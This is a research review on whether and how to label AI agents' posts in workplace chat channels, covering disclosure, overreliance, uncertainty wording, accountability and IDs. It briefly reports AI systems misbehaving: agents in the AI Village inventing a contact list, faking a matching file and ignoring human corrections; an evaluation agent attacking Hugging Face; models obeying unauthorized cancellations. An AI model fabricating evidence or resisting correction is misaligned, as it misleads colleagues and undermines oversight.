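This objection applies most clearly to a pasted draft. If the database lead posts "The migration is safe, please verify", the engineer may reasonably ask why the lead didn't verify it. The objection is weaker when an agent posts from its own account, because no colleague sent the message. A reminder to verify made people more selective about AI advice on the logic questions, so the same note may help readers and still reduce their goodwill toward the sender.

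The case closest to an agent posting in a person's name came from one interviewee, who complained that the company's AI assistant sent messages on the interviewee's behalf without saying so: "I feel like it definitely should mention that." This is only one opinion, but it suggests that some senders also want a label, even though they would bear any disclosure penalty.

Survey respondents also rated how important various qualities were in a co-worker, with about half rating a human and the rest an AI. Those rating an AI put more weight on most of the qualities related to transparency, such as showing sources and signalling uncertainty, while those rating a human put more weight on accountability. This suggests that colleagues reading a post from "Migration Check" would want the agent to give evidence for its claim and a person to answer for the result.

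### Low-quality AI work from colleagues

Workers outside Microsoft also complain about unchecked work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites a survey of US desk workers in which 38% said they had received "workslop", or low-quality work a colleague had produced with AI. They estimated they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it, about 2% of a full-time job.

Both figures depend on people's own judgement of what AI produced. Since people are poor at recognizing AI text, they may have blamed AI for some bad human work and overlooked some good AI work. The survey figures also do not show whether disclosure would save any of those hours. Labeling a bad message "AI-generated" would not make it quicker to check, but a note that nobody had checked it might save some time, because the engineer could send it back at once instead of discovering the problem halfway through.

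### Calling an agent an "employee"

Companies also decide how to describe their agents to staff. In July, Dunham (2026) reported in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that some managers check an AI's work less carefully when they think of it as an employee. Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did the research.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a March draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), describes a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organization or workflow charts.

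The researchers then ran an online experiment and analysed the results of 813 of these managers. Each had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the introduction told some managers that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

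Across all managers, the "employee" description had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed agents on their charts. The table gives estimates for that group.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
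| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their corrections that were right, fell by about 16%. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) says that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the drop occurred in only one group. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that the word "employee" makes managers in general careless, which the experiment did not find.

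The result for the smaller group also needs some caution. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, only about 60 of them saw each version of the introduction. The evidence that these managers reacted differently from the others is fairly strong for accuracy and for requests for another reviewer, but the difference in responsibility did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Companies that list agents on charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that neither company size, working in technology, nor daily use of AI produced the same pattern, but other differences between the companies could still matter.

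The introductions also differed in more than one word. In the "tool" version, the managers had used the AI themselves, while in the "employee" version, ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and had been on the team for six months. Managers might feel less responsible for a draft by a subordinate, whatever the company calls it. But the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and managers checked Alex's drafts no less accurately, so delegation alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

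Wiles may have been too harsh in telling Dunham that managers who ask for another reviewer are "just kind of kicking it down the road". The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a second review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalized them if they had found more. Among managers at companies with agents on their charts, the "employee" description made these decisions better match the managers' actual performance, so some of them may have recognized that they had missed a lot. In a real company, though, the second review would take up a colleague's time.

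In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a summary for MIT, Krass concludes that giving agents names and putting them on the org chart creates as many problems as it solves. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues can't support that comparison, because they did not measure the productivity gains from using agents.

Both the "tool" and the "employee" versions disclosed an AI, so the study did not test identity labels. It suggests that the description next to the word "AI" may matter in the release channel. If the company treats agents as staff, a post from "Sam, AI release engineer" might get a less careful check than one from an "AI migration checker". Approving a migration resembles the managers' task because in both a person signs off on something an AI prepared. But a one-line chat message is much shorter than a budget document, and its text may contain no errors for the engineer to find.

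Readers may also miss the description. About a quarter of the managers in the "tool" group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, even though the introduction had told them.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Naming the owner on each post might remind them to check what the agent writes, but it might also reassure the engineer that someone has already checked it. The experiment tested neither effect.

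### Agents that represent a colleague

Some agents post in a person's name and also try to reproduce that person's judgement. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) call these "twin agents" in *From Role to Person*. A twin agent answers questions while a colleague is away, drawing on that colleague's knowledge, views and style.

*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in July, at a large consulting firm whose employees can train agents on their own knowledge. The firm randomly chooses which employees get credit for the agents they create, and whether to combine similar agents. The experiment does not vary how the agents are labelled.

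Suppose the database lead's twin agent posts "Tonight's database migration is safe to run", and the engineer is surprised because the lead is usually cautious. Andersson and Elmqvist's analysis suggests three explanations:

- The agent has an incomplete picture of the lead, who would have asked for a fresh backup first.
- The engineer is wrong about the lead, who really does think the migration is safe.
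- The language model made a mistake, for example by inventing a test result or telling the engineer what the engineer wanted to hear.

The engineer can't tell from the message which of these is true. If the message seems doubtful, the engineer may think less of the lead, who may never have seen it, or blame the agent for a view the lead holds. The engineer still couldn't tell which case applied from the label "AI-generated", because an AI wrote the message in all three. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that readers also need to know whether the agent is passing on something the person wrote or guessing what the person would think.

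Engineers may also find it harder to express doubt about the lead's agent than about an anonymous tool, because questioning the agent can look like questioning the lead. Some might prefer to run the migration without raising their doubts.

These arguments come from design discussions about an unfinished simulated workplace, and no participants tested them. Andersson and Elmqvist also go too far when they claim that colleagues can't learn when a person's twin agent is likely to fail because the colleagues have no independent access to that person's views. The engineer can ask the lead the next morning and will see whether the migration works. Their claim is more convincing for matters of judgement, such as how much risk the lead would accept, especially if the lead is away for weeks.

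Andersson and Elmqvist think a twin agent should never impersonate the person it represents or commit to actions on that person's behalf. By that standard, the lead's agent could report what the lead had written about the migration, but it should not post the assurance under the lead's name and photo as if the lead had sent it.

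## What could a label say or do beyond naming the source?

An identity label can't help readers tell an agent's right posts from its wrong ones, but other designs might. A label could link to evidence, state how sure the agent is, name a person who answers for the post, or show whether anyone checked it. A chat tool could also require readers to take an extra step before acting on a post. Links to sources have the most promising result so far. In one experiment, they led people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Uncertainty wording and required steps have had mixed results. Slack recommends showing a post's review status, but no experiment covered here directly tests a label that does so.

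None of this research took place in a workplace channel. Most participants were online workers who answered questions about food, medicine or trivia and had little to lose by being wrong.

### A required step before acting

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people's quick judgement so that they think before deciding. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

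When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once agreed with it 64% of the time, while people who faced a forced step agreed 48% of the time. The forced step raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without the AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forced steps undid a little less than half of the harm.

The forced steps also had drawbacks. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with a forced step (57%) and without one (56%). Since forced steps helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that they hurt slightly when it was right, lowering success from roughly 72% to 67%. Participants also rated the designs with forced steps as more complex. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from them when the AI was wrong.

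A newer experiment used tasks closer to office work and found less of an effect. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had prepared for five writing tasks, such as tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group clicked "Proceed" before giving a final verdict. The other groups had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, consider what would happen if its most important step failed, or do both.

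None of the forced steps reduced overreliance significantly more than the plain button did. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question worked best, but its only significant advantage was over the what-if question. In a second analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who answered the assumptions question were less likely than the button group to judge the work correctly. The experiment therefore gives a company little reason to replace a button with a question.

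Timing may explain why the older experiment found a larger effect. Its participants had to think, wait or ask before they saw the AI's suggestion, whereas the people reviewing drafts saw the question only after they had read and rated them. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it would matter in a release channel, where an engineer reads "safe to run" before reaching any button. An agent could instead post the test results, ask the engineer for a judgement and only then give its own.

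Slack advises developers to require confirmation before an agent takes an action with real consequences, and to show a preview that the user can approve, change or reject. A preview gives people something to check, but *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of software for literature reviews, points out that a checkpoint only looks like oversight if people click through it without checking. The study's 63 participants rated their trust in AI summaries without additional human checking at 3.02 out of 5 on average, and those who expected the software to save more time tended to trust it more.

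### Saying how sure the agent is

A statement of doubt could show readers which posts to check, if the agent is less sure when it is wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Large Language Models' Uncertainty Expression*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. Half of the AI's answers began with a statement of doubt for some of these people, worded either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonally, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", depending on the person's group.

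| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers only | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some answers with "There is uncertainty, but" | 77.6% (not significant) | 67.9% (not significant) |
| No AI | 58.4% (matched the AI's answer by chance or research) | 74.2% |

The first-person wording improved accuracy without slowing people down, but made them less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). A company that sells an agent may therefore hesitate to make it sound unsure.

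The improvement is less useful than it seems because the researchers chose at random which answers would sound unsure, so the wording gave no clue to which ones were wrong. People in the "I'm not sure" group were about as accurate on the unsure answers (75.7%) as on the confident ones (73.6%), so they probably became warier of the system as a whole, which helped because it was often wrong. With a mostly accurate agent, the same wariness could do more harm than good.

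Language models can estimate their own uncertainty, but they are often overconfident when they are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested such estimates with 192 people, using medical questions. Participants saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, red shading on the words with the highest estimated uncertainty, or no estimate.

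The shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers, and the scores for each step also led them to check other sources, such as the web, less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays looked quite different, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from that of appearance. Still, the results suggest that people may treat an uncertainty display as a substitute for checking. In the experiment with meals, too, a notice that gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than an explanation alone.

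For the migration, a label that states a specific gap in testing might be more useful than a confidence score. The engineer can tell what to check from "I have not tested this on a full copy of the data" but not from "82% confident." These experiments did not compare the two kinds of label.

### Sources and explanations

Links let readers check an agent's claim against another source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 Americans hard trivia questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an AI's answers. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

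| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average time when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 minutes |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 minutes |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 minutes |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 minutes |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why wrong answers were so persuasive even without explanations or links. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links alone lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points. They also raised agreement with right answers, though that rise was not statistically significant by itself. Still, links clearly affected the two kinds of answer differently, as a good label should.

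Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit when the answer was wrong. A fluent paragraph about why tonight's migration is safe could similarly weaken the benefit of a link to the test results. Explanations did less harm when their faults were visible. People relied less on answers that contradicted themselves, such as one that claimed skin contains more water than lungs but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

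People took about 11 seconds longer with links when the AI's answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. The larger risk is that links reassure readers who never open them. Participants clicked a link in only about 28% of the cases where links came without an explanation, yet links made them more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, which an agent's may not be.

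Slack advises developers to have their agents cite sources in each response that uses them. It also recommends that an agent summarizing a finished task include any steps it skipped and why. An engineer could learn more from a note such as "Restore test skipped: no recent backup" than from any statement about who wrote the post.

### Review status and a responsible person

A review-status label would work by correcting readers' assumptions about whether a person checked the post. *Label Over Logic?* offers the nearest evidence. People rated comments that contained reasoning errors, and average trust was 3.69 with a "Human" label, 3.39 with "Human+AI", 3.06 with "AI+Human", 2.93 with "AI" and 2.83 with no label. Labels that mentioned a human tended to raise trust in these flawed arguments, although "AI+Human" scored only slightly higher than "AI".

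Mixed labels like these show that a person took part, not that anyone checked the result. But the pattern suggests a danger in marking a post "reviewed". If the database lead only glanced at it, the label would give an unchecked claim the lead's credibility. A "not reviewed" label avoids that danger on the post itself, but it may add little to "AI-generated", since Altay and Gilardi's readers seemed to assume full automation unless told otherwise.

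A "reviewed" label would also need a definition. In *Unspectacular Feed*, a November study of crediting on social media, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) asked 15 creators to document how AI had altered images of a conflict. For the same gravesite image, six chose "color recalibration", three chose "visual enhancement" and two chose "audio cleanup", although the image was a still. Seven of the 15 found the crediting time-consuming, but 11 thought the effort added credibility. The EU guidelines' standard of human review would avoid some of this confusion, but a person would have to spend time reviewing every post.

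A label that names a responsible person would give readers someone to ask about the post. No experiment covered here tests whether naming someone also prompts that person to check the post or falsely reassures readers. In the social media study, 14 of 15 viewers said that a creator's disclosure record influenced their trust in a post, which hints that people care about a named person's record. Slack suggests a page where users can review what an agent has done on their behalf.

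### Wording, placement and icons

Research on label design mostly concerns images on social media, so it is a weak guide to a line of text in a work channel. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes a study in which Gamage and colleagues compared ten designs that varied in tone, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. All ten made people believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but trust in the label depended on the design. The paper also summarizes other research, which found that people understood "AI generated" correctly but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead.

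Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about origin with labels about harm, which warn that content may mislead. In LeeYouk and Karahalios' summary, both kinds reduced belief in misleading social media posts, but labels about origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts. Labels that mentioned harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. In a release channel, the equivalent would be "this may be wrong". If every post carried that label, it would become another general warning, so someone would have to decide which posts need it. A company could reserve it for posts about changes that nobody has tested.

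Even a plainly worded label may confuse people. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, cite several studies in which social media users were unsure what AI labels meant. Icons can be even vaguer; Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, argues that the sparkle symbols common in AI products do not always show exactly what is AI-generated. This is a designer's judgement rather than a test result, but the words "AI agent" are a safer choice than an icon.

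A label's position affects how people divide their attention. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, a laboratory study of 30 people, found that participants looked at labelled pictures of faces more often than unlabelled ones, but more briefly each time, with no increase in total viewing time. A long label beside a one-sentence post might likewise compete with the post for attention.

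About two-thirds of the 40 news readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred a detailed disclosure of AI use, and most of those who preferred one line wanted to be able to open the details. Detailed disclosures reduced trust and subscriptions but led people to check sources more. An engineering team might welcome less trust and more checking, even though a newspaper may not.

Asking staff which label they like is therefore a poor way to choose one. Viewers in the social media study gave 135 pairs of ratings to posts about the conflict, and in 26 of those pairs the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but did not trust the image.

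### The migration post under five labels

Suppose an AI agent called "Migration Check" posts "Tonight's database migration is safe to run" from its own account. The predictions below combine evidence from different tasks, so they are more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size.

| Label | Likely effect on the engineer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Judges the post by the agent's name and record, and accepts many wrong posts | Fairly high |
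| "AI-generated" | Behaves almost as with no label | Fairly high |
| "AI-generated, not reviewed" | Believes right and wrong posts somewhat less, and perhaps checks more | Low |
| Named owner with links to the test results | Accepts fewer wrong posts and about as many right ones, if the results are current | Moderate for the links, low for the owner |
| Required confirmation | Takes longer, and catches more errors only if the step involves looking at evidence | Low to moderate |

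The second prediction changes if the post appears under the database lead's name, because readers would then learn something new from the label "AI-generated". *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-written code changes less than human-written ones, while 35.2% trusted them as much or more. Reviewers with more exposure to AI-written changes did not differ significantly from the rest. The survey measured reported attitudes rather than decisions, but the results suggest that many engineers would trust the post less if they learned that the lead didn't write it.

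A "Not reviewed" label should matter most in the same case, because it contradicts what the lead's name implies. But colleagues could misread its absence on other posts, and the label is open to the same objection Microsoft employees raised to "please verify".

The links could work better here than in the trivia experiment, because a failed test directly contradicts "safe to run", while a web page may need careful reading. An old test that passed would make a false "safe to run" more believable, so the label should show when the test ran and on which version of the plan.

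People required to confirm a post would probably start clicking a bare "I confirm" button by reflex. A box where they had to enter the number of records the test migrated would be harder to fill in without opening the results. That would combine a forced step with a source, which was not tested in any of these experiments.

### An experiment that a company could run

A company could test these predictions during ordinary work by randomly assigning labels to channels. It should randomize channels rather than people, because members of a channel see the same posts and discuss them. Each channel would keep its label for at least three months, so that the company could compare the first weeks with the last and see how much of any effect remains once people are used to the label. Ideally, it would test the owner's name and the links separately as well as together.

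Real accidents are too rare to count, so the agent would also make some errors on purpose. It might report that a test had passed when the results show that it failed. Its request for approval would look ordinary, but software would block the change if an engineer approved it. The planted errors should be about as common as the agent's real ones, since a sudden increase in mistakes would lead people to distrust it. Engineers in every channel should be able to find the test results, even where the label doesn't link to them.

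The main obstacle is the number of channels needed. Suppose engineers approve 80% of planted errors without a label, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. If all decisions were independent, it would need about 81 planted errors per label. But decisions in the same channel resemble one another, so the company must multiply that number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per channel and ρ is the correlation between those decisions. With ten errors per channel and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. Each label then needs about 227 errors, or 23 channels, and all five labels need 115 channels. A smaller company could compare two labels, perhaps "AI-generated" and links to the test results.

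For each label, the company should record:

- how often engineers approve planted errors, and how often they approve sound changes
- whether they open the test results first
- how long they take to decide
- how they rate the agent, its owner and the annoyance of the label

The company should tell staff in advance that the trial includes harmless errors, but not when they will appear, and managers should not see individual results. The announcement would probably make everyone more careful, so the trial would understate normal overreliance, but the effect would be the same in all the channels. Before starting, the company should also decide how many sound migrations it would be willing to delay to stop one faulty one. Otherwise, if a label stops faulty migrations but also delays sound ones, people could disagree about whether it worked.

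## Should agents' posts be labelled even if readers judge them the same?

An identity label probably does little to change how readers judge a post from an agent's own account, but a company may still have reasons to require one. Colleagues may have a right to know who is speaking, someone has to answer for what an agent posts, investigators need to know which decisions people made, and other software may need to treat AI text differently. These reasons are strong when an agent posts unreviewed text in a person's name, and much weaker when a person has edited and approved a draft. Most writing on these questions is legal or technical argument about the public internet, so only some of it applies to workplace channels.

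### A claim not to be misled

Suppose an agent posts "Tonight's database migration is safe to run" under the database lead's name. The migration is safe, and the engineer who reads the post would have run it anyway. No harm follows, but the engineer now has a false belief about who vouched for the migration. A letter with a forged signature is objectionable for the same reason, even if every sentence in it is true.

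Andersson and Elmqvist explain that this matters between colleagues because readers trust the person an agent speaks for, and the model is only the means of communication. The engineer relies on the lead's record and on being able to hold the lead to the assurance. An agent that uses the lead's name takes advantage of both, although the lead has given no assurance.

This argument applies only where readers would otherwise believe something false. "Migration Check" misleads almost nobody when it posts from its own account. A pasted draft is harder to judge. People accept a manager signing a letter an assistant drafted, because the signature shows that the manager stands behind the letter, not that the manager chose every word. Similarly, the lead's name gives the engineer the right impression if the lead has checked the claim about the migration. If the lead pasted the draft unread, the name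 misleads the engineer, though more about whether the lead checked the claim than about the use of AI.

*Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019), which criticises laws that would make bots identify themselves, points out that doubt about whether an account is human can have artistic value. Their example is a Twitter account that posts magical realist story ideas and may or may not be automated. A release channel has no artistic purpose, so this is not a reason to leave agents unlabelled there.

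### Someone who can answer for the post

A company can't discipline an agent, and a court can't make one pay damages, so Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that at least one human should be able to answer for each agent's actions. They compare the link between agent and human to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a legal reason for this link: nobody can assess whether a person was negligent without first identifying the AI that acted and the human who sent it.

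*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how organizations lose this link. Several people may share an agent's account, or the company may not connect the agent to an owner. An agent may also serve many people without any record of whose task it was doing, which is a risk with an agent that anyone in a channel can tag. The report recommends that every agent have its own ID and a named owner, and that it never run on the credentials of the person it acts for. The rule on credentials would prevent an agent from posting with the database lead's own Slack token.

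But accountability doesn't always require a visible label. Chan and colleagues stress that a system can link an agent to a person without showing everyone who that person is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes letting an affected party ask the vendor to trace an agent, rather than requiring agents to disclose their operators all the time. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), individuals and small firms have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every platform their agents use.

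Privacy matters less in a release channel, where colleagues already post under their own names, and speed matters more. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by an agent from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face contained the attack, but learned where the agent came from only when its investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI. An engineer who doubts the post about the migration has until tonight to ask someone, so the owner's name next to the post would help more than a log that an administrator can search next week.

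### A record of what people decided

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", which holds that people should be able to find out which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization.

After a faulty migration, investigators would want to know whether the database lead had judged it safe, approved the agent's claim without reading it, or never seen the claim. The remedy might be better tests in the first case, fewer approval requests in the second, and tighter limits on the agent in the third. If the agent posted with the lead's token, the channel would show the same sentence under the lead's name in all three cases.

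The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, record AI use and human responsibility separately. Under their *AI Coding Assistants* policy, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies that a contribution meets the project's legal terms. That person must review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" tag records the use of AI, partly so that the project can track how AI's role changes. The rules grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, who insisted on human accountability, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

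A company could keep similar records of an agent's posts without showing them to every reader, so the argument from records supports detailed logs more directly than a visible label.

### Marks that software can read

Labels may be more useful to software than to people. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as its past incidents. Other programs could check the ID and refuse a risky interaction, much as a browser warns about a website without a valid security certificate. In a workplace, a search tool could use labels to leave out agents' posts when an engineer wants to know what colleagues decided. An agent that summarizes the channel could avoid reporting that "the database lead confirmed the migration" when another agent wrote the message.

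Reid and colleagues describe what can happen when agents don't know where information came from. In mid-2025, several agents in an experiment called the AI Village were organizing an event together. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

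A tag showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list. Reid and colleagues don't consider such tags a complete fix, and agents that ignored repeated corrections from people might have ignored a tag too. Machine-readable tags like this also don't need to be visible to human readers.

### Who wrote a message and who may decide

Even a perfect record of authorship would not show whether the sender had the authority to make a decision. Suppose the database lead asks a shared agent to run the migration once the tests pass, and the agent agrees. An hour later, someone posts "Don't run it tonight." Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that this cancels the agent's promise only if it comes from the lead, someone the lead has named to decide, or someone the company's policy authorizes. Rank doesn't confer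 this authority, so a senior manager may lack it even when a junior colleague whom the lead has put in charge has it.

Under this rule, a cancellation counts if someone with the power to cancel chose to send it, whether or not an AI wrote it. An AI-drafted cancellation that the lead pastes in counts. One that the release manager types by hand doesn't, unless company policy gives the manager that power. If an agent posts one in the lead's name without the lead's knowledge, it doesn't count either, even though it looks identical to a valid one. An identity label would give readers a reason to check the agent's message, but they would still need to find out who had authorized it.

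Wei and colleagues tested six language models in scripted workplace chats where the model promised to do something later, such as book a room or deploy a service. With no policy on who could cancel, two of the larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague without authority told them to. Forgetting explains only part of this, because they dropped only 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

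When the requester cancelled a task and a bystander then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models also wrongly restarted it in 67% to 100% of runs. In a release channel, the same mistake could start a migration that the database lead had called off.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel raised the share of chats handled correctly from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol. When five models kept a ledger of their promises without the policy, they recorded cancellations from unauthorized people as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of chats correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. Similarly, a company that logs every approval has to decide whose approval counts.

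The rule allows for caution, because a company can authorize anyone it chooses. For example, it could let every engineer pause a migration but only the lead restart it.

The experiment also suggests how machines might use an identity label. Without a policy, gpt-6.1-sol usually obeyed a colleague's direct cancellation, but when the cancellation came from a bot, it checked with the requester in 97% of runs. An agent posting in a person's name might avoid that check. The bot's message was also worded differently, so its identity may not fully explain the result. The chats were synthetic, and real colleagues would probably object when an agent dropped their request.

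### Objections to a general rule

Lamo and Calo accept that disclosure can be reasonable for particular bots, such as those that sell things, but they object to requiring it from all bots everywhere. Labels do little about harms that come from the number of bots, since thousands of them can make a politician look popular even if each one is labelled. Enforcement could also make anonymous people identify themselves to prove that they are human. Once all bot speech is labelled, platforms and foreign governments can easily find and block it.

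Other writers disagree about how much these problems count against such laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that careless labelling rules could silence lawful human speech, but considers California's narrow law a possible model. *Everything Is Not Terminator* supports a revised version of the California bill and rejects the idea that all laws on bot speech must be unconstitutional.

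The First Amendment restricts the government, so the constitutional argument doesn't stop a private company from setting rules for its own channels. Anonymity also matters less among named colleagues. But an agent that posts constantly will still bury other messages, whether or not it has a label. Lamo and Calo's advice to aim each rule at particular bots, settings and harms also suits a company. For example, a rule to label agents' posts about changes to the live database is easier to justify and enforce than one to label all AI text.

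Clutter is a more practical objection. Slack calls noise a top concern for teams in channels. The Linux kernel developers had a related dispute in July 2026 over their policy of asking contributors to name the AI model they had used. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked for views on Christian Brauner's proposal to write only "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already removing the tags, and Corbet asked whether the change would stop this. A later version of the policy uses the shorter tag.

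A short label largely answers this objection if the details are available elsewhere. The kernel's tag is both label and record, so shortening it also removed the model's version, which could matter if one version turned out to make a particular mistake. A chat tool can display "AI agent" and store the version out of sight. Slack also advises developers to combine related notifications, and five updates combined into one message would need only one label.

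Labels can also give false assurance. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* adds that an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, so people who relied too much on IDs might accuse the wrong person.

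An identity label carries less of this risk than a certificate because it shows only that an AI wrote the message, not that the message is right. The chat tool can also confirm that software sent it. The objection is much stronger against a label such as "reviewed by the database lead", because the lead may have approved the message without checking it. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. To guard against this, they suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

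Another objection is that labels stigmatize useful work. Lamo and Calo argue that treating all bot speech as one category prejudges it. An engineer who muted every post with an AI label would miss a correct warning that a backup had failed.

A company can reduce this risk by deciding which alerts nobody may mute. Labels can also be more specific about what the AI did. In the kernel discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding notes such as "design, codegen, tests" to the tag. But more specific wording may not remove the disclosure penalty, and that penalty is a good reason not to require labels on people's own messages where the other arguments for them are weak.

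The line between AI-written and AI-edited text is also unclear. Lamo and Calo mention that hybrids of humans and bots would make disclosure rules especially hard to write, but set the problem aside. The database lead might write a sentence, ask an AI to shorten it and then change a word. Counting the AI's words would not reliably separate writing from editing, since changing "safe" to "unsafe" adds only two letters but reverses the message.

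A rule can avoid much of this difficulty if it depends on who decided to send the text. A message that an agent wrote and sent without a person's approval needs a label, and the chat tool can often record when this happens. The kernel policy also tells contributors not to list basic tools such as text editors. Some cases will remain unclear, but an agent's post clearly needs a label when the agent sends it by itself in a colleague's name.

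The most serious objection to labelling is that people should be required to check a message rather than disclose the tool they used. A false assurance about a migration does the same damage whether a person or an agent wrote it. Microsoft employees who described good practice with AI mentioned checking far more often than disclosure. *I Smell a Bot*, a legal comment on California's SB 1001, also recommends that lawmakers go beyond transparency.

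The kernel developers require both checking and disclosure, and the two can support each other. When an agent posts on its own, a label can warn readers that no person has checked the post. But once a competent person has checked the facts, it is much harder to say what colleagues lose by not knowing that an AI helped with the wording.

### Applying the arguments to the four kinds of post

| How the post reached the channel | Would readers be misled without a label? | What accountability and records require | Case for a visible label |
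|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts from its own account | Rarely, if its name and profile are clear | A named owner and a record of whose task it was doing | Moderate, mainly to show the owner |
| The agent posts unreviewed text in a person's name | Yes, about who is speaking and probably about who checked | Separate credentials for the agent and a record of who authorized it | Very strong |
| A person approves the agent's text before it goes out | Possibly, about how carefully the person read it | A record of who approved it and what they saw | Moderate, and review status matters more than authorship |
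| A person pastes in an AI draft | Mainly if the sender hasn't checked it | The sender's name, since the sender answers for it | Weak if the sender has checked it |

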